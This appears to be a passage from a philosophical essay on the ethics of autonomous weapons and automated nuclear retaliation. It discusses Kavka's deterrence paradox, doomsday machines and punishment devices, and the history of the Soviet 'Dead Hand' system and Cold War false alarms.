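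Strawser answers that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014). If spears and bombers are acceptable, he sees no reason to object to drones. This answer is not quite enough, because an enemy can shoot down a bomber, and Kahn could say that the justification disappears only when the risk reaches zero.

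Uwe Steinhoff, who discusses Kahn in "Killing Them Safely" (2013), denies that extreme asymmetry makes killing wrong in itself. One reason to agree is that a police marksman on a roof may shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage, even though the gunman cannot hit him. The danger to the hostage is enough to justify the shot, whether or not the marksman is also in danger.

Kahn can accept this, because he wants armies that face no risk to behave like police. A police marksman may not shoot a gunman who is asleep, but the law of war lets soldiers kill sleeping enemies. Neither McMahan's view nor Walzer's implies that an army loses this permission when it replaces its infantry with machines. For McMahan, liability depends on responsibility for an unjust threat, so the attacker's own safety is irrelevant. For Walzer, soldiers are legitimate targets because they are dangerous, and a sleeping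 artilleryman is still dangerous to the towns his battery will shell tomorrow. Kahn's objection therefore has force mainly where one side is so strong that the other can no longer threaten anyone. In a more equal war, both sides could use autonomous weapons and still face serious danger.

Risk may also matter as evidence of good intentions. Walzer looks for a willingness to accept danger as a sign that soldiers really want to spare civilians. Olsthoorn replies that if a drone endangers the local people less than a manned aircraft would, insisting on the aircraft means risking more lives to prove one's courage. He thinks restraint is more essential to the military profession than bravery. But he also cites a Taliban commander's claim that each drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. Even if riskless killing is not wrong in itself, people who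 regard it as cowardly may take revenge for it.

### A machine that need not kill

Wood, who elsewhere defends weapons with humans out of the loop, raises a different problem for the view that machines should take the soldier's place. He argues that the advantages of autonomous weapons remove the need to kill. He grants everything optimists claim for these weapons: they aim better than people, think faster and feel no fear. An army also loses no life when the enemy destroys one, so the weapon can move closer, wait and make sure of its target.

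Necessity rules out killing where less force would do. An army usually wins by making enemy soldiers unable to fight, and killing them is one way to do this. An infantryman who tried to shoot his enemy in the leg would often miss and be killed himself, so we do not expect him to try. These reasons do not apply to a machine with perfect aim and no life to lose, so it should shoot an insurgent in the knee and leave him for the police to arrest. Wood also points to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which recognised that disabling men is sufficient and outlawed certain exploding bullets because they made death inevitable.

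The objection applies only to autonomous weapons designed to kill. Wood shares the engineer John Canning's hope for a "dream machine" that would saw an enemy's rifle in half without harming him. Riesen uses the same idea to argue for developing autonomous weapons, since states that banned them would lose the chance to fight with less killing.

The main weakness is practical, since a bullet in the thigh can cut an artery and a man with a shattered knee can still fire or detonate a vest. A weapon also cannot sink a warship without endangering its crew. Wood accepts that necessity does not rule out lethal weapons if they are more effective, but he thinks states must demonstrate that they are before using them. He also thinks a machine can refer the decision to a human when an attack is expected to kill.

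### Defending other people

Nobody's life depends on the machine's survival, but people's lives may depend on what it does. Suppose a gunman is about to fire into a crowded clinic when an autonomous weapon arrives. A shot at his legs has an 80% chance of stopping him in time, and a shot at his chest has a 98% chance. If the shot fails, he kills three people. On average, 0.6 innocent people die if the weapon aims at his legs, and 0.06 if it aims at his chest. The principle of necessity permits the chest shot, although it is more dangerous to him, because the leg shot would not protect the patients as well.

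Wood accepts the principle behind this, since he says police may use lethal force to protect bystanders if nothing less would be as effective. But he would still require human permission for lethal force, and if nobody answered the machine's request in time, it could use only force not expected to kill. He admits that civilians or friendly soldiers might die, but replies that non-lethal weapons would cause far fewer deaths on average. This average counts the gunman's life equally with the patients' lives, although the patients are not liable to be killed and have a stronger claim to protection.

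Wood also allows people to give a machine "blanket permissions" in advance to use whatever force it judges appropriate. That would save the patients, but the machine would then decide by itself when to kill, much as in MacIntosh's cases. Their disagreement is then about how narrow the permission should be.

Cases of this kind are common in war. An enemy gun crew that poses no threat to the drone above it may be shelling a town. The necessity objection is strongest where the machine is guarding only itself or replaceable equipment. If a man with a rifle approaches an unmanned supply depot, the army can let him shoot the robot while it tries to disarm him, and it can't claim self-defence on the robot's behalf.

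### What guilt does

MacIntosh treats guilt mostly as a harm to soldiers, but a soldier who expects to feel guilty has a reason to check more carefully before he attacks. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who treated American veterans of Vietnam, feared what would happen when technology removed that reason. Olsthoorn reports that in what Lifton called "numbed" warfare, the fighter is so far from his victims that he doesn't need to dehumanise them, because psychologically they do not exist for him. Lee's findings suggest that a drone's camera can bring the victims back into view, but an autonomous weapon need not show them to anybody.

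Guilt can also restrain people too much. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* describes a soldier so conscious of his enemy's humanity that he forgets the defenceless people who need him to fight. MacIntosh's proposal would help in such cases, but it would also remove the restraint of soldiers who are right to hesitate.

Guilt is also worth preserving for a reason unrelated to its effects. In "Moral Luck" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Others rightly tell him that he is not to blame, but we would think less of him if he agreed too quickly. By feeling regret, he acknowledges that he killed someone. A soldier who kills a civilian in a justified attack is in a similar position, as is a commander whose autonomous weapon does so.

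This counts against arranging killing so that nobody feels anything about it. It does not require anyone to be traumatised, and the dead gain nothing from a soldier's suicide. Riesen agrees to some extent, because he hopes that guilt will move from young soldiers to the companies and governments responsible for their wars. Even if blame never vanishes altogether, the people who share it may never learn whom they killed. An army could at least require the commander who released a weapon to find out who died and answer the families' questions.

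## Whether a machine may carry out a threat that a person should not

An enemy may doubt that a government would retaliate if he attacked. He has less reason to doubt a weapon that responds by itself, because a machine cannot feel guilt or lose its nerve. Such a weapon can therefore be useful before anybody dies, by discouraging the attack. People who defend autonomous weapons as a deterrent rely on this, and the boldest of them recommend a machine because it would carry out a threat that a decent person would not.

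### Stopping an attack and punishing one

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. A state deters by denial if it convinces an enemy that his attack would fail. It deters by punishment if it convinces him that he would suffer for the attack afterwards, even if it succeeded.

Suppose a small country lines its border with autonomous guns that fire on any armoured column crossing it, and warns its neighbours, but one of them invades anyway. The threat has failed to deter the invasion, but carrying it out still protects the country, because the guns destroy the leading tanks and the rest turn back. The crews are liable to be killed, on Walzer's view because they are combatants and on McMahan's if they are responsible for an unjust threat. The country still needs good grounds to expect that the guns will not fire on buses or on tanks whose crews are surrendering.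 But it doesn't need a special theory of threats to justify letting them fire, because firing defends it against the invasion.

Now suppose that the country relies instead on a missile that would destroy its neighbour's capital, and the neighbour overruns the country in a day. Launching the missile would kill a million people, most of whom had no part in the invasion, and would not drive out the invaders. The threat was meant to prevent the invasion, and it is hard to say what purpose the launch would serve now that the threat has failed.

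Many acts of retaliation fall between these cases, since a strike on the enemy's remaining missiles might prevent a second attack. The puzzle is clearest when retaliation can no longer achieve anything. *Justification of Deterrent Violence* (Farrell, 1990) raises the general problem that it is not obvious how warning a person that we will harm her affects whether we may do so once she has ignored the warning.

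### Kavka's paradox

Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asks whether it can be right to intend retaliation of this kind. He imagines a nation that can prevent a rival's nuclear attack only by threatening a nuclear strike in return. It has to mean the threat, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. The nation also knows that if the rival destroyed it by surprise, striking back would be wrong, because millions of innocent people would die, survivors everywhere would find it far harder to rebuild, and the extra fallout might wipe out the human race.

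Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and defines it by four conditions. To prevent a very harmful and unjust attack, the defender probably has to intend to retaliate by harming innocent people if the attack happens. That intention would very likely prevent the attack. The attack and the retaliation would both do great harm, but the retaliation would do roughly as much as the attack or less. Finally, if the attack came, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

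Kavka argues that in such a situation it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on, because forming it probably saves an enormous number of lives and harms nobody. This contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious, since a man who has resolved to kill his neighbour at the next insult is not innocent merely because the neighbour never insults him.

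Kavka answers that people who apply the principle judge an intention only by the intended act. That usually works, since intentions seldom have other important effects. But a deterrent intention changes what the enemy does, and if it succeeds, the occasion for the act never arises. Unlike the man with the rude neighbour, the leader who forms a deterrent intention need not want to kill anyone.

Kavka assumes only that a person should do the most useful thing when it would avert a disaster involving serious injustice and carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill innocent people deliberately could accept this, unless they also think it is wrong to intend or risk such killing. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan also rejects the argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it requires a wrongful intention, though he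 thinks there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence.

Some possible objections are ordinary. The philosopher David Lewis observes in *Devil's Bargains* (1984) that forming the intention might be too risky or unlikely to work, might damage relations between the two sides, and might be worse than other means of dissuasion. Deterrence might even work without the intention, since an enemy who can see the missiles cannot be sure that they won't be launched. Kavka himself expects few real cases to meet his conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

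A good leader who accepted Kavka's argument still could not simply decide to form the intention to retaliate. She knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a rational and good person does not intend what she sees conclusive reasons against. Kavka infers that she might have to corrupt herself, for example through a re-education programme that taught her to care more about retribution than about innocent lives. He also mentions two alternatives from the literature on conflict, which are to hand control of the weapons to people who are eager to punish or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. With a machine, she could make the threat credible without changing her character.

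### Carrying out a threat that has failed

She would need neither a machine nor a new character if it were rational to retaliate after all. David Gauthier argued that it can be in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). Let *q* be the chance of an attack without the threat and *r* the chance with it. Let *A* be the harm that the attack would do and *R* the further harm of retaliating. Somewhat simplified, the threat is worth adopting if

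(*q* − *r*) × *A* > *r* × *R*.

The left side is the harm that the threat can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of having to keep it. Once an attack has happened, the leader can no longer prevent that harm by retaliating, and retaliating costs *R*. Gauthier nevertheless thinks she should retaliate. MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) gives Gauthier's reasoning in two steps. It is rational for her to intend to retaliate because having that intention is best for her, and if an intention is rational, so is the intended act.

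MacIntosh uses this idea, known as resolute choice, in one of his arguments for autonomous weapons. A commander makes a demand of the enemy and commits herself to using a weapon if he refuses. The threat works only if he can predict that she will not reconsider. If he still refuses, she releases the weapon and lets it finish. She judges her actions by the strategy they belong to, because someone who judged each act separately could never gain that strategy's benefits.

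MacIntosh himself raises the obvious objection that she has not had the strategy's benefits, because it was meant to deter the enemy and failed. She might retaliate to make her later threats more credible, but after a nuclear war there may be no later threats. Gauthier's argument may show that it is useful to be the sort of person who retaliates. A reputation for a violent temper can also be useful, because people take care not to provoke you, but that doesn't make it sensible to hit someone who provokes you.

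Keeping a promise is easier to defend than carrying out a threat. If two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest, the one whose crop is brought in first can keep her word and still be better off than if they had never agreed. A leader who carries out a threat that failed to deter is worse off than if she had never made it. Gauthier came to think that this difference matters, and his 1994 theory was meant to count only keeping the promise as rational. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), MacIntosh argues that neither version of Gauthier's theory makes it rational to keep the promise or carry out the threat. On his view, an agent who would gain by forming such an intention should first change her aims, so that acting on it serves her new ones.

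In MacIntosh's solution, the leader comes to care more about carrying out the deterrent strategy, or about its expected outcome, than about whatever first led her to adopt it. When deterrence fails, she therefore wants to retaliate and does not feel that she is acting against her own interests. This answers the charge that she is irrational, if people can change their desires in this way, but learning to want a city's destruction does not make her any more entitled to destroy it. The solution also looks very much like the self-corruption that worried Kavka, and it fits badly with MacIntosh's assumption that the commander has morally acceptable goals.

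### Giving the threat to a machine

In MacIntosh's doomsday case, a machine carries out the leader's threat. Its great advantage is that nobody can recall it, so the enemy knows it will respond to an attack however anyone feels about retaliating by then. MacIntosh regards a resolute person, who would carry out the threat as planned, as a human version of such a machine. If we doubt that a person should carry out the threat, he thinks we can automate it, because it may "be rational and moral to arrange the doing of things" that one could not rationally or morally do oneself.

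It would be alarming if people could generally arrange for others to do what they may not do themselves, such as commit murder. The doomsday machine differs because of when the leader acts. When she switches it on, nobody has attacked, and the machine makes an attack less likely. By the time it fires, the attack has happened, and firing can no longer deter it. She may therefore have had a good reason to switch it on, even though nobody would have a good reason to fire.

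If a doomsday machine fires, however, its owner will have killed the victims by switching it on, just as a man who sets a trap kills whoever walks into it. In one respect she is in a worse position than Kavka's leader, who only forms an intention and can still repent after the attack. She has deliberately given up that chance, so switching on the machine needs a stronger justification than forming an intention would.

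MacIntosh's other case concerns a weapon so destructive and indiscriminate that no use of it could satisfy distinction, necessity and proportionality. He thinks a state might still be permitted to threaten to use it. The threat would need to have very good effects and make it "fantastically unlikely" that anyone would have to carry it out. The risks of the weapon going off by accident, corrupt use and human error would also have to be extremely small. MacIntosh suggests that an enormously sophisticated artificial intelligence might guard against these dangers better than people. It could process complicated information fast enough, and no official could abuse his control of the weapon.

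MacIntosh says that such a threat is arguably permissible under the laws of war as well as morally. The legal part is doubtful. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a planned use of weapons would violate humanitarian law, threatening that use would violate it too. (The judges could not agree on whether a state might ever use nuclear weapons lawfully when its survival was at stake.)

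It is also unclear what kind of intelligence the machine should have. It must be able to tell a nuclear attack from a meteor or a faulty sensor. But if it also understood morality, it would recognize after a real attack that firing could only kill innocent people, and it would not fire. An enemy who knew this would not fear it. The machine must therefore be very good at judging facts but unable to act on the most important moral reason in the situation. This is an odd requirement for MacIntosh, since he elsewhere replaces human control with "meaningful moral control", under which the right thing happens. He could reply that morality controls the decision to install the machine, but the machine would still be designed to do the wrong thing when it fires.

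### Devices that punish wrongdoers

Before autonomous weapons became a practical question, philosophers had thought about automatic retaliation in order to understand ordinary punishment. In "The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish" (1985), Warren Quinn starts from the right to protect oneself, which permits putting up a fence that is dangerous to climb. He then imagines machines that detect a crime, catch the person responsible, establish his guilt and lock him up. They act too late to prevent that crime, but people who know about them have a reason not to commit one. Quinn thinks the right to self-protection covers these machines as well as the fence.

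Quinn goes on to argue that if people may set up such machines, they may also threaten punishment and carry it out themselves. On his account, the right to punish follows from the right to threaten. He therefore uses the machine to show that a person may carry out the threat, not to claim that a machine may do something a person may not.

In *The Doomsday Machine*, Lawrence Alexander (1980) imagines a much harsher device, a satellite that detects every crime and the criminal's state of mind. It disintegrates anyone who knew that his act was a crime and had no excuse or justification, even if he only parked too long on purpose. It never harms anyone who acts by mistake, under duress or in the heat of passion, and everyone knows how it works. Nobody can stop the satellite after a crime, even if the authorities want to show mercy.

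Most people think that hanging pickpockets is excessive, so they should find the satellite monstrous. Alexander tries to weaken this reaction with the case of a burglar who telephones a householder to say he is coming. The burglar warns that he has a bad heart and that a long search for the valuables may kill him. The householder hides them on the top shelf of his closet anyway, and returns to find the burglar dead. Hardly anyone would say that the householder had punished burglary with death. Alexander thinks the satellite is morally similar to hiding the valuables, because both deter by making a wrong dangerous to commit, and the wrongdoer knowingly takes the risk.

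Alexander concludes that harm imposed to prevent a wrong does not have to be proportionate to that wrong, provided that the person has no right to do what triggers the harm and has had adequate notice of it. If five hundred people are sunbathing illegally on a courthouse lawn, he thinks the sheriff may put an automatic machine gun on the roof, tell them that it will open fire in five minutes, and leave. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the argument. Unlike the householder, who did not create the burglar's weak heart, the sheriff brings in a deadly weapon to deal with people who are merely in the way.

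Alexander is less sure about a case that more closely resembles MacIntosh's. A castle owner comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser in the moat. The trespasser knew about the crocodiles, but the owner could call them off with a whistle. Alexander leaves open whether the owner must do so. He remarks that if the owner must, people have a strong incentive to build machines that nobody can call off, and he compares this with what philosophers have said about nuclear deterrence.

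If the owner does have a duty to whistle, it seems odd that he could escape it by throwing the whistle away beforehand. MacIntosh would reply that without a whistle there might be fewer trespassers, and he may be right. But that reply defends the owner's earlier choice by its effects on other people, and the man in the moat still has the same complaint.

### The wrongdoer's fellow citizens

The moat's victims are trespassers, but retaliation against a city kills people who have not attacked anyone, and Alexander's two principles do not cover them. A child in the enemy's capital has done only what she had a right to do. She may have had notice of the device, but notice does not help her, because she cannot avoid the harm by behaving well. Alexander calls his satellite a "Doomsday Machine", though he admits in a note that the term properly means a device that destroys everyone rather than selected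 individuals. His use of the name blurs the difference that matters most for nuclear deterrence.

The attacker deserves blame for the deaths of his fellow citizens because he knew what the device would do, but the people who deployed it may still have wronged those citizens. Suppose Alexander's satellite killed a thief's daughter instead of the thief. The thief would have knowingly brought about her death, but the people who programmed the satellite would still have wronged her.

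Another reply is that citizens share responsibility for what their government does. On McMahan's account, some civilians may be liable to attack if they contribute enough to an unjust war. That might apply to a minister or an adviser who urged the attack, but it cannot apply to all of a million people, many of them children or opponents of the government. A missile strike would kill them along with anyone who was liable.

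The literature on self-defence and punishment gives little support to extending the right this far. David Boonin saw a reason to reject Quinn's theory in his objection that if self-defence justified punishment, it would also justify punishing the innocent. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, tries to show that the theory does not have this result, and he does not defend the result itself. Quinn thought it wrong to punish someone merely as a means of deterring others, because that would use the person objectionably. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, thinks self-protection can justify such punishment. But even if we may punish an offender to deter other people, it does not follow that we may kill people who have committed no offence to deter their leaders.

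The right to protect oneself therefore supports the guns on the border and perhaps some automatic penalties for wrongdoers, but not a device that destroys cities. Anyone who wants to justify such a device has to argue that preventing a catastrophe outweighs the rights of the people the device would kill.

### Who may begin a war

Donovan Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, objects to a different feature of weapons that respond by themselves. Just war theory traditionally requires that a legitimate authority, usually a state, decide to go to war. Phillips asks what happens when a state deploys a system in peacetime and leaves it to decide when to fight. He mentions automatic nuclear retaliation as an example, but mostly discusses conflicts with armed groups. He is not concerned with a commander who releases an autonomous weapon during a war her government has already begun.

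In Phillips's main case, a system that monitors armed groups around the world discovers a real and imminent threat that diplomacy cannot deal with. It attacks before any official has time to respond, and it kills only people who are liable to be killed. Phillips asks who went to war. The government did not know that fighting was about to start, so it is hard to say that the state decided on it, and a machine has no authority of its own.

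Phillips draws on the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji to explain the requirement's practical purpose. Citizens should be able to veto a war fought in their name, because their opposition is evidence that the government is fighting for its own ends. The people whom a war is meant to help should also have a veto, because they can better judge whether they need the help. If most Kuwaitis had objected to the Gulf War of 1991, that would have suggested that the Americans were wrong to fight it. Neither group can veto a war that a machine starts without human approval.

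One reply is that the state authorised the system in advance. Phillips answers that the system's defenders want it to serve justice rather than the will of the state, and that citizens would still have no veto over the particular war. A more radical reply is to drop the requirement, on the ground that an otherwise just war does not become unjust because the wrong body began it. Phillips takes this seriously, and finds it hard to imagine that a sufficiently competent machine would have started the Iraq War.

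Advance authorisation seems more promising for retaliation than Phillips's discussion suggests. If an enemy really has attacked, the enemy started the war, and a parliament could have debated for years beforehand whether the machine should respond. Parliament could also require the system to shut down unless members voted every year to renew it, which would give citizens a regular veto, though not on the day of the attack. But advance authorisation does not help if the machine responds to an attack that never happened. The machine would then have started a war against people who had done nothing, when it was authorised only to retaliate.

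### An illustration with numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such errors matter. Suppose a country's leaders would never fire their nuclear weapons, and the enemy suspects this. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy will launch an attack that kills 10 million people, which gives 100,000 expected deaths a year. An automatic system would cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, but if an attack came, the system would kill another 50 million people in the enemy's country. Expected deaths would then be 0.1 per cent of 60 million, or 60,000 a year.

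The system saves 40,000 lives a year on average if it never fires by mistake. A false trigger would kill 50 million people, so a yearly chance of 0.08 per cent (40,000 divided by 50 million) would cancel that gain. If the chance is higher, the country should prefer leaders who would never fire.

| Arrangement | Expected deaths at home | Expected deaths in the enemy's country | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
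| Leaders who would never fire | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Automatic system, no false triggers | 10,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Automatic system, 0.05% yearly chance of a false trigger | 10,000 | 75,000 | 85,000 |
| Automatic system, 0.08% yearly chance of a false trigger | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

This assumes that the enemy does not retaliate after a false trigger. If it retaliated and killed 10 million people, the limit would fall to about 0.067 per cent.

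A yearly chance of 0.08 per cent amounts to an average of one false trigger in 1,250 years. Nobody could establish by waiting that a machine was this reliable. Even a machine with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a false trigger, more than ten times too high, would have a 60 per cent chance of running for fifty years without one. Engineers would have to rely on tests and on reasoning about what might go wrong, and neither would give much assurance if they had overlooked a way the machine could fail.

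The comparison also leaves out other ways to prevent an attack. If better diplomacy or well-protected weapons could bring the yearly chance of an attack below 0.6 per cent, fewer people would die on average than with a flawless automatic system, even if the leaders never fired. Although expected deaths are lower with a reliable machine, Kavka's argument does not apply to it, because he requires that retaliation do roughly as much harm as the attack or less, and here it does five times as much. A system that killed 10 million people would meet his condition. If it deterred equally well, it would remain the better choice until the chance of a false trigger reached 0.8 per cent.

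### What a rights-based critic would still object to

A critic who thinks that people have a right not to be killed, whatever the benefits to others, will object even to a machine that never fires by mistake. The second column of numbers shows one reason. The system raises expected deaths from this conflict in the enemy's country from zero to 50,000 a year, so that 90,000 fewer people die at home. If the enemy's country has 200 million inhabitants, each now faces a yearly risk of 1 in 4,000 that they have no reason of their own to accept. Simpson and Müller could not defend the system either, because they allow an army to use a weapon only if it makes the civilians it endangers safer than they would otherwise be.

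The critic will also object that the system depends on people being in danger. A driver endangers pedestrians but doesn't need them to be in danger to get to work, whereas a threat against a city deters only because the people in it are in danger. In *The Just War* (1968), the theologian Paul Ramsey compared this to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the front bumpers of cars. Even if everyone drove carefully and no baby was hurt, it would be a terrible way to treat babies. Walzer points out that the comparison is imperfect, since people under a nuclear threat are not tied to anything and mostly live as usual. This makes the wrong less cruel, but they are still put at risk to influence somebody else.

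A defender could reply that only the threat is used to deter. If the system fires, deterrence has already failed and the deaths serve no purpose. This is correct, but it hardly helps the defender, because killing people for no purpose is no easier to justify than killing them for a bad one. A better reply is that switching on the system only imposes a risk, and that we accept many activities that sometimes kill innocent people.

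Kavka distinguishes between deliberately risking a death and risking that one will later kill deliberately, which helps the critic. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger takes the first risk, and a mild young man who joins a violent gang takes the second. The leader who switches on the system resembles the gang member more than the driver, because the possible deaths are not accidents. If the system fires after a real attack, it does what she built it to do. She has also gone further than the gang member, who may still refuse to kill when the time comes.

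Some believers in rights might accept the system as a temporary measure if nothing else would work. Kavka notes that Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel, who defend strict moral limits on what we may do to people, acknowledge that exceptions might be necessary to prevent a catastrophe. An attack that killed 10 million people would be a catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance of one each year adds up to about 40 per cent over fifty years. Someone who accepted the system on these grounds would still expect the government to keep looking for a defence that did not depend on killing the inhabitants of a foreign city, and to switch the system off as soon as it found one.

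## Automatic retaliation in practice

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state to building a machine that would carry out a nuclear threat by itself. Its system, Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", is the closest thing to a real test of the argument for automatic threats.

### What Perimeter was for

In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the late Cold War called *The Dead Hand*, traced Perimeter to the late 1970s. NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", an attack that would kill them before they could order a reply.

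The best-documented part of Perimeter is a way of sending orders when ordinary communications have failed. A rocket carrying a radio transmitter broadcasts the launch order in flight, directly to missiles in their silos. Blair (1993) gave an early public account of a 1984 exercise in which a radio station in the Moscow military district sent the order to one of these rockets. The rocket relayed it from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The United States had rockets that did much the same, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* points out, but Perimeter became notorious for the idea that nobody would have to launch its rockets.

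According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the system physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime until the leadership sent a preliminary command. This command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if the post had confirmation of nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the officers there would have had. According to an extract from a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, the final decision rested with a junior officer in a bunker.

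### Whether it was ever automatic

The people who worked on Perimeter contradict one another. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, conducted for the Pentagon. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said the country had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were destroyed. He said light, radioactivity and excess air pressure would trigger it without anyone pushing a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he answered that the system was not switched on and would be activated only in a crisis.

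Nine months later Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, with sensors for light, radiation and seismic shock. The party official responsible for military industry approved it, but the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes another general, Andrian Danilevich, who said the Soviets had explored such systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. But several other interviewees said the Soviets had deployed the automatic trigger for use in crises.

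Surikov had no obvious reason to deny that his superiors adopted his design, and Soviet documents support him. According to Podvig, they show that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but the idea lacked enough support among the leadership and the system never operated in that mode. Blair (2014) nevertheless wrote that the Soviets had "automated retaliation". The public evidence is against this claim, but it does not cover what Russia has done since the Soviet period. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, cite a former commander of Russia's rocket forces who said Perimeter had been improved and was functioning.

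### A threat that nobody announced

The Soviet government did not tell the United States about Perimeter. According to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012), Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, later called this secrecy utter stupidity because Perimeter could deter only an enemy who knew about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the same complaint in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

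Secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant to influence the Soviet leaders themselves. Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed one of its developers for Wired in 2009, reported that it was supposed to restrain them. A leader who sees an alarm on a screen and believes that he must fire within minutes or never may fire too soon. If he knows that others can retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the alarm is real. This is a good reason to have a system that survives an attack, but it doesn't require the system to be automatic or the enemy to know about it.

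Perimeter also addressed a different problem from Kavka and MacIntosh's, in which a leader can retaliate but may be unwilling to. Soviet planners took the will to retaliate for granted and worried that nobody would be left to give the order. American presidents dealt with the same worry by authorizing some generals and admirals in advance to launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Blair says the Soviets found this unacceptable in a political system built on central control. Both Perimeter and advance authorization let a state answer a surprise attack. Only fully automatic retaliation would remove the possibility that the survivors decide against it, and the Soviet leadership seems to have stopped short of that.

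The automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed was much closer to the philosophers' device. The leadership would have switched it on in a "threatening period" and notified the adversary. Since this never happened, Perimeter is not evidence that such a machine deters. The absence of an American attack is not evidence either, because the Americans had many other reasons not to attack a country with thousands of warheads. The episode does show that a government with strong reasons to want automatic retaliation studied it closely and, as far as anyone can tell, decided against it.

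### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD) in Colorado and at other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that the stations had detected no attack, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

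In June 1980 a cheap computer chip failed in NORAD's communications equipment and put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. NORAD was the main one of four key command centres, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). On 3 June, screens at some of the others showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern, the screens in different places disagreed, and NORAD's own sensors showed no attack. Engineers left the faulty equipment running to find the cause, and on 6 June it produced a second false alarm. The next day the defence secretary, Harold Brown, sent President Carter a memorandum about the problem.

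In the most famous case, on the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system accepted for service only nine months earlier signalled the launch of one American missile and then several more. Its computers automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellite's images did not confirm a launch, and the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. He later said he had thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that the Americans would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and that he did not yet trust the new system. Investigators reportedly found that its software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

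Podvig thinks the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war somewhat exaggerate the danger, since officers higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. He finds no sign that the General Staff considered acting on it. If it had, it would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions.

The American and Soviet false alarms differ in what they show about automating the response. In 1979 and 1980 the American sensors worked, and the errors arose between them and the screens. A program that compared the sensor data with the screens could have dismissed both alarms, perhaps faster than the officers did. In 1983 the Soviet warning system misread the satellite data, and routine checks did not find the error. Petrov had the images to go on, but he also believed that a war would not start with only a few missiles. A programmer could have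 written that belief into the machine as a rule, but an enemy who learned of the rule would have known how many missiles it could fire without triggering a response.

People also ignore orders that are meant to leave them no choice. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. A machine would presumably have obeyed at all thirty. This makes the human system look safer, but a strategist might distrust it, because officers who dismiss a false order may also dismiss a real one.

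### How often a machine would fire by mistake

False alarms are much more common than these stories suggest. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that in eighteen months the American warning system had produced 147 false indications serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks, and four that were even more serious. Officers dismissed all of them, most within a minute or so.

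Suppose a machine had received the same alarms, a hundred a year, and its checks had failed on one in every 200. It would have fired by mistake about once every two years. In the earlier illustration, an automatic system did more harm than good if the yearly chance of a false trigger was above 0.08 per cent. To stay within that limit, the machine could wrongly act on no more than one alarm in 125,000.

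These figures do not apply directly to a system like Perimeter. An alarm is only a report that missiles may be coming, whereas Perimeter needed explosions on Soviet soil and the loss of contact with Moscow. None of the three famous alarms would have met those conditions. The best way to estimate the risk is probably to list the failures that would have to happen together and ask how likely that combination is. The American research organisation RAND has used diagrams called fault trees in this way to study how a false signal from the Dead Hand could lead to war. The method's weakness is that one event may cause several of the failures. For example, a large explosion at an ammunition depot might trigger the sensors and cut the cables at the same time.

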